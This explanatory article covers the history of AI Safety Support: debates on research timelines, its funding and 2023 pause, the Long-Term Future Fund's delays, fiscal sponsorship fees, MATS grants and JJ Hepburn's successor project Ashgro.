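Tao Lin, whose exchange with Hepburn appears in *All of JJ Hepburn's Comments + Replies*, doubted that the work could be done so early. Lin argued that nobody in 2026 would be confident in a solution meant for the AI of 2050, because too little was known about how machine learning would behave at larger scale, and that research is much harder while models are small. Lin preferred to develop theory now and adapt it as models improved, and would include a test on an AI as intelligent as a dog even if none was likely to exist by 2036.

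Hepburn agreed that a solution from 2026 probably wouldn't suit a system built in 2050. But his plan was to have the idea in 2026 and the finished system by 2036. This answers the concern about dates but not Lin's main point. If researchers need capable models to test their ideas, starting earlier won't necessarily let them finish earlier, and the last few years before TAI are more valuable than the first few. But waiting is also risky, because a good test model might arrive only shortly before TAI does. Lin's objection is a better reason for leaving time to test and revise than for starting late.

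Another commenter passed on the objection that anyone who isn't already among the top few researchers is much more likely to solve alignment after some years of training. On this view, most people should disregard the possibility of TAI before about 2040 and aim to be most useful once they are senior. The commenter replied that less experienced people might be able to contribute to a five-year plan and might learn nearly as much from working on one as from studying, and thought both points were somewhat true.

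Hepburn had noticed the same tension, writing that planning to study first and do research afterwards would put pressure on the time available for schooling. Someone who began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2021 would have finished in 2026, Hepburn's target date. With a deadline of 2040, they would have fourteen years to use what they had learned. The field as a whole can plan for both dates, with experienced researchers working to the early one while beginners train for the later one. But an individual newcomer has to choose, and the best compromise is probably to learn by working on a real research problem, as the commenter hinted, because the work may be useful even if TAI comes early.

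## The 2023 closure and the hosting of other projects

Hepburn planned fifteen years ahead for the field, but AISS seems to have seldom had enough money for more than one year. Its recorded grants totaled $425,000 by July 2022. According to *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future Fund gave $200,000 each, and Effective Altruism Funds gave $25,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluates applications on behalf of wealthy donors, who decide what to give. Its *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists the $200,000 as general support from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with Rethink Charity as the receiving charity. The $25,000 came from the LTFF. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021), in *July 2021*, describe it as six months' salary for Hepburn to continue his one-to-one support and work out what to do next. Evan Hubinger,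 the fund manager who wrote up the grant, thought AISS's future was unclear and said he would be disappointed to see Hepburn take a day job.

The doubt about AISS's future is surprising so soon after a $200,000 grant recommendation. Linsefors had left that year, which may explain it. Tallinn's money may also have been slow to arrive, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that some recommended grants might never happen.

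The Future Fund got its money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and shut down when FTX collapsed in November 2022. AISS lost one of its two largest funders, and other projects that had lost funding were now applying to the LTFF too.

### The pause

Hepburn announced the indefinite pause on 30 July 2023. AISS had already been inactive for a while, and he wanted to make the pause official rather than wait until he had time for a longer explanation. He called it a pause because AISS might reopen one day, possibly under someone else. He wrote that lack of funding was only part of the reason and that he wasn't looking for offers.

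When a commenter asked whether he had burnt out or run out of money, Hepburn said both. AISS had run out of money while waiting for a decision from the LTFF. By then, even full funding would not have helped, because he didn't want to be running AISS the next time it needed money.

Another commenter thought the project closed entirely for lack of funding, but added that a project like this is hard to restart because people who don't get paid tend to quit and move on. Hepburn's answer suggests that raising money was a large part of what wore him out, so a shortage of money could have caused the burnout even though a late grant could no longer fix it. A grant for several years, or someone else to do the fundraising, might have prevented it. Still, Hepburn knew his own reasons better than the commenter did, and he never said that fundraising was the only strain.

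### One funder's silence and another's doubts

A few weeks before the announcement, Hepburn had talked to someone who could have funded AISS for a year. This donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF still hadn't decided. The donor assumed the fund had plenty of money, and so took the delay to mean that its managers knew of some problem with AISS. A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learned that the LTFF was short of money.

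The donor's reasoning was sensible given what they believed. Suppose a donor is 60% confident that a project is good and thinks the fund is rich. Good projects should then get a fairly quick yes, so a long silence might follow 20% of good applications and 60% of weak ones. By Bayes' rule, the donor's confidence falls to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 33%.

Now suppose the donor knows that the fund is short of money. The fund can still reject weak applications promptly but has to keep good ones waiting, so silence might follow 80% of good applications and 40% of weak ones. The donor's confidence in the project rises to 75%. These percentages are invented, but they show how the same silence can count for or against a project, depending on how much money the donor thinks the fund has.

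Hepburn drew the second conclusion, writing that the LTFF would already have rejected AISS if it had been below the fund's normal standard. He may have been too confident. The fund had raised its standard twice since November 2022, so AISS could have met the old one and been borderline under the new one. Decisions on some applications were also late only because the managers were overworked.

Asya Bergal, who was about to step down as the fund's chair, described that overload in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). The LTFF received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. Most of its managers had other jobs and generally gave it three to ten hours a week. Bergal had pushed for the change from fixed rounds to rolling applications. She still thought it had brought in better grants, but it left the managers with many separate deadlines to track. The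 collapse of FTX then brought more applications and made each decision harder, because less money was available.

The fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, while the mean over its whole history was 54. The periods differ, but the gap suggests that a few people waited a very long time. Bergal acknowledged this, apologised to applicants and accepted a fair share of the blame. Hepburn didn't say how long AISS had waited, but it was probably one of the slow cases.

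The fund's finances were as bad as Hepburn had heard. In August 2023, EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, estimated that it could spend $1 million a month on projects that met the LTFF's standard, but expected about $120,000 a month in donations. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had promised to add two dollars for every dollar given, which would bring the total to $360,000 a month and leave $640,000 of projects unfunded.

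Bergal had already put a stronger warning on the application form that the fund was "low on capacity" and might miss applicants' deadlines. She encouraged people with urgent requests to apply elsewhere as well. Most readers would take this to mean that the staff were short of time, so AISS's donor would not have learned from it that the fund was short of money.

This is why Hepburn put better communication ahead of faster decisions. The LTFF needed more fund managers to decide faster and had trouble hiring them, but it could have explained its shortage of money to everyone who was waiting in one email. Hepburn could have shown that email to the donor, who might then have supported AISS, the LTFF or both. A general notice about the fund's finances would avoid most of the risk that applicants would treat "we are waiting for money" as a partial promise of a grant.

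Some evidence suggests that openness would have brought in money. The LTFF's managers published an appeal for donations on 29 August, a month too late for AISS. By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with Open Philanthropy's contribution, and one of its managers no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months or so. Open Philanthropy's matching offer also gave donors a reason to give, so the donations can't all be attributed to the appeal.

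Like the donor, the LTFF's managers relied on other people's judgement. A former manager wrote in a comment on Bergal's post that they had so little time that they leaned heavily on personal networks and sometimes on Open Philanthropy's opinion of an applicant. They found new organisations with large budgets especially time-consuming to assess. If funders copy each other like this, three rejections may reflect only one person's doubts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method offers some protection because it favours projects that excite at least one assessor, even if others are unenthusiastic.

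The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026. Its managers promised in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* to answer everyone with an outstanding application and to tell people directly if they passed an application to the fund's successor. With applicants' permission, they had shared almost all applications with Lightcone Commons, a new platform that plans funding rounds about every three months. Decisions there may take longer than the LTFF's median of 29 days, but applicants can tell a hesitant donor roughly when to expect one.

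The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has full-time staff and takes applications at any time. EA Funds calls quick and reliable replies one of its top priorities, but declined to give target response times until it was confident it could meet them. It promised a first report with figures by the end of 2026.

### How fiscal sponsorship works

AISS ran out of money, but the Australian charity behind it stayed open because it also held money for other people. Rethink Charity had once hosted AISS in the same way.

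Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* outlines the usual steps. Once a project and its sponsor have signed an agreement, funders pay grants to the sponsor, which issues contracts, pays salaries and expenses, and files the required returns. The sponsor also has to check that the project spends the money on a charitable purpose.

Most sponsors keep a percentage of a project's income. Ashgro, the sponsor that Hepburn now runs, typically charges 5% to 10%, depending on the project's size, staff and complexity. A $200,000 grant would leave the project $190,000 to spend at the lower rate and $180,000 at the higher one. A project that needs the full $200,000 after the fee has to ask for about $210,500 at 5% or $222,200 at 10%. For a team of two or three people, the fee is probably less than the cost of a part-time administrator.

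### The projects behind AI Safety Support Ltd

The largest known project at AI Safety Support Ltd was MATS, a research mentoring programme that began as a collaboration with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,538,000 to the charity for the programme's third cohort. The website of Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists two later awards, *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) and *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024).

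| Date | Amount | For | Named recipient | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $1,538,000 | Third cohort | AI Safety Support | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort | AI Safety Support | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | $732,631 | Winter 2023–24 | AI Safety Support | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2024 | $2,381,609 | MATS 6.0 and 7.0 | AI Safety Support | Open Philanthropy |
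| June 2024 | $3,382,029 | MATS 6.0 and 7.0 | MATS Research | Good Ventures |
| October 2024 | $709,567 | Extension | AI Safety Support | Good Ventures |

The May and June 2024 entries probably describe the same support, later increased and moved to MATS's own organisation, because both consist of two grants for the same two rounds of the programme. Excluding these entries, the charity was still the named recipient of about $4.2 million for MATS, roughly ten times AISS's recorded grants. The November 2023 award came four months after the pause, so Hepburn was right that hosted projects would continue.

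Another project was Holtman Systems Research, for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $269,000 in the first half of 2023, with AI Safety Support Ltd as the receiving charity. The entry is marked "Equivalency Determination", a procedure American funders use to establish that a foreign charity is equivalent to an American one. By 2024 the project was receiving its grants through an American sponsor, so this procedure was no longer needed.

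The hosting grew quickly, according to Australian charity register figures reproduced in CivicGraph's *AI Safety Support Ltd*. The charity's revenue rose from $154,000 in 2021 to $3.0 million in 2022 and $5.7 million in 2023, presumably in Australian dollars. In 2023 it had the equivalent of 2.3 full-time staff and received only $896 in donations, so nearly all its income came from other sources such as grants. It passed on $4.7 million as grants that year, all but $131,000 of it abroad (CivicGraph, 2026).

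AISS ran out of money in a year when its charity took in $5.7 million, because funders had given most of that money for particular projects. Hepburn could not spend MATS's grants on career calls, for example. The charity ended the 2023 financial year with only $27,000 after subtracting what it owed. Sponsorship fees can pay for the staff who do the paperwork, but here they evidently left little for free services.

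### Ashgro

Hepburn's next project, Ashgro, does the same kind of hosting from the United States. It is a Delaware nonprofit corporation and a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts. Some foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts from which people give to charity) will give money only to organisations of this type.

Ashgro existed before the closure, although a commenter on the closure called it Hepburn's new project. Its revenue in 2022 was about $80,000, according to Siviq, which summarises American charities' tax filings. In one mission statement, apparently an early one, Ashgro promises to support anyone who wants to contribute to AI safety, especially new and aspiring researchers, which was also AISS's purpose. In its later statement, it mentions only operating projects on AI alignment. Hepburn may therefore have set up Ashgro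 as an American home for AISS before hosting became its main business.

Ashgro's revenue reached $2.1 million in 2023 and $4.2 million in 2024. If it charged its usual fee on all of the 2024 revenue, it earned between about $210,000 and $420,000 for its own operations. This income is steadier than any AISS had, because it comes from many projects and doesn't depend on one funder's decision about Ashgro. It would still fall if AI safety grants declined overall.

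A recent job advertisement from Ashgro names Hepburn as chief executive and gives examples of the work. Staff check whether expenses comply with the rules, send invoices to the UK government, transfer prize money and work out how much tax to withhold from it. In one case they had to find out why deposits from a set of grants weren't arriving, then solve the project's cash-flow problem. Applicants start with a work sample, which Ashgro anonymises before reviewing, and later stages include two or three hours of real tasks with their future manager. That fits Hepburn's earlier complaint that application forms show too little of what people can do.

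The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Ashgro as the receiving charity for many projects, including the research groups Timaeus and Orthogonal in 2023, Apart Research and Decode Research in 2024, and Catalyze Impact in 2025. In the 2026 round, donors were to give $150,000 to AISafety.com and at least $227,000 to AI Safety Camp through Ashgro. AISafety.com now provides much of the information that newcomers used to get from AISS, and Linsefors has helped to recruit for the camp. Hepburn has stopped advising beginners himself, and his staff do the accounts for some of the people who now advise them.

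A project that joins Ashgro can accept grants from almost any source without spending the time and money to found a charity. Ashgro handles the project's accounting, tax compliance and employment paperwork, and the project can check its remaining funds through an online portal. Ashgro works with projects in most countries. Plex, the coordinator of the information site AISafety.info, credits Ashgro with "shielding us from bureaucracy" and helping to pay a team spread around the world. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus praises Hepburn and his staff as responsive and knowledgeable. Both testimonials come from Ashgro's own website, so they were unlikely to be critical.

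Ashgro's *FAQs* describe an arrangement known as Model A, or comprehensive sponsorship. Besides paying a fee, the project legally becomes part of Ashgro, and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee. A founder may choose the research and run the team day to day, but Ashgro is responsible for the money and can refuse an expense. A sponsor answers to the tax authorities for what its projects do, so it can't fully follow the approach AISS liked to describe as "helping instead of vetting".

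American charity law also bars sponsored projects from supporting candidates for office and limits how much effort Ashgro can devote to influencing legislation, though it allows non-partisan policy research. These rules hardly affect a mathematician with a research grant, but they could be a serious problem for a group that wants to campaign for new AI laws.

Another drawback is that the project depends on its host. If the sponsor closes or has a dispute with the project's leader, the project may have to find a new host before it can pay anyone. The leader should therefore make sure the initial agreement covers how the project can leave and take its remaining money.

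Ashgro recommends itself mainly to projects that are temporary or too small to manage their own charity. Its 5% fee helps explain why larger projects leave. A project with an income of $2 million would pay $100,000 a year, which could cover much of the cost of its own administrator. Timaeus received its Survival and Flourishing Fund grants through Ashgro in 2023 and 2024, and through its own corporation from 2025.
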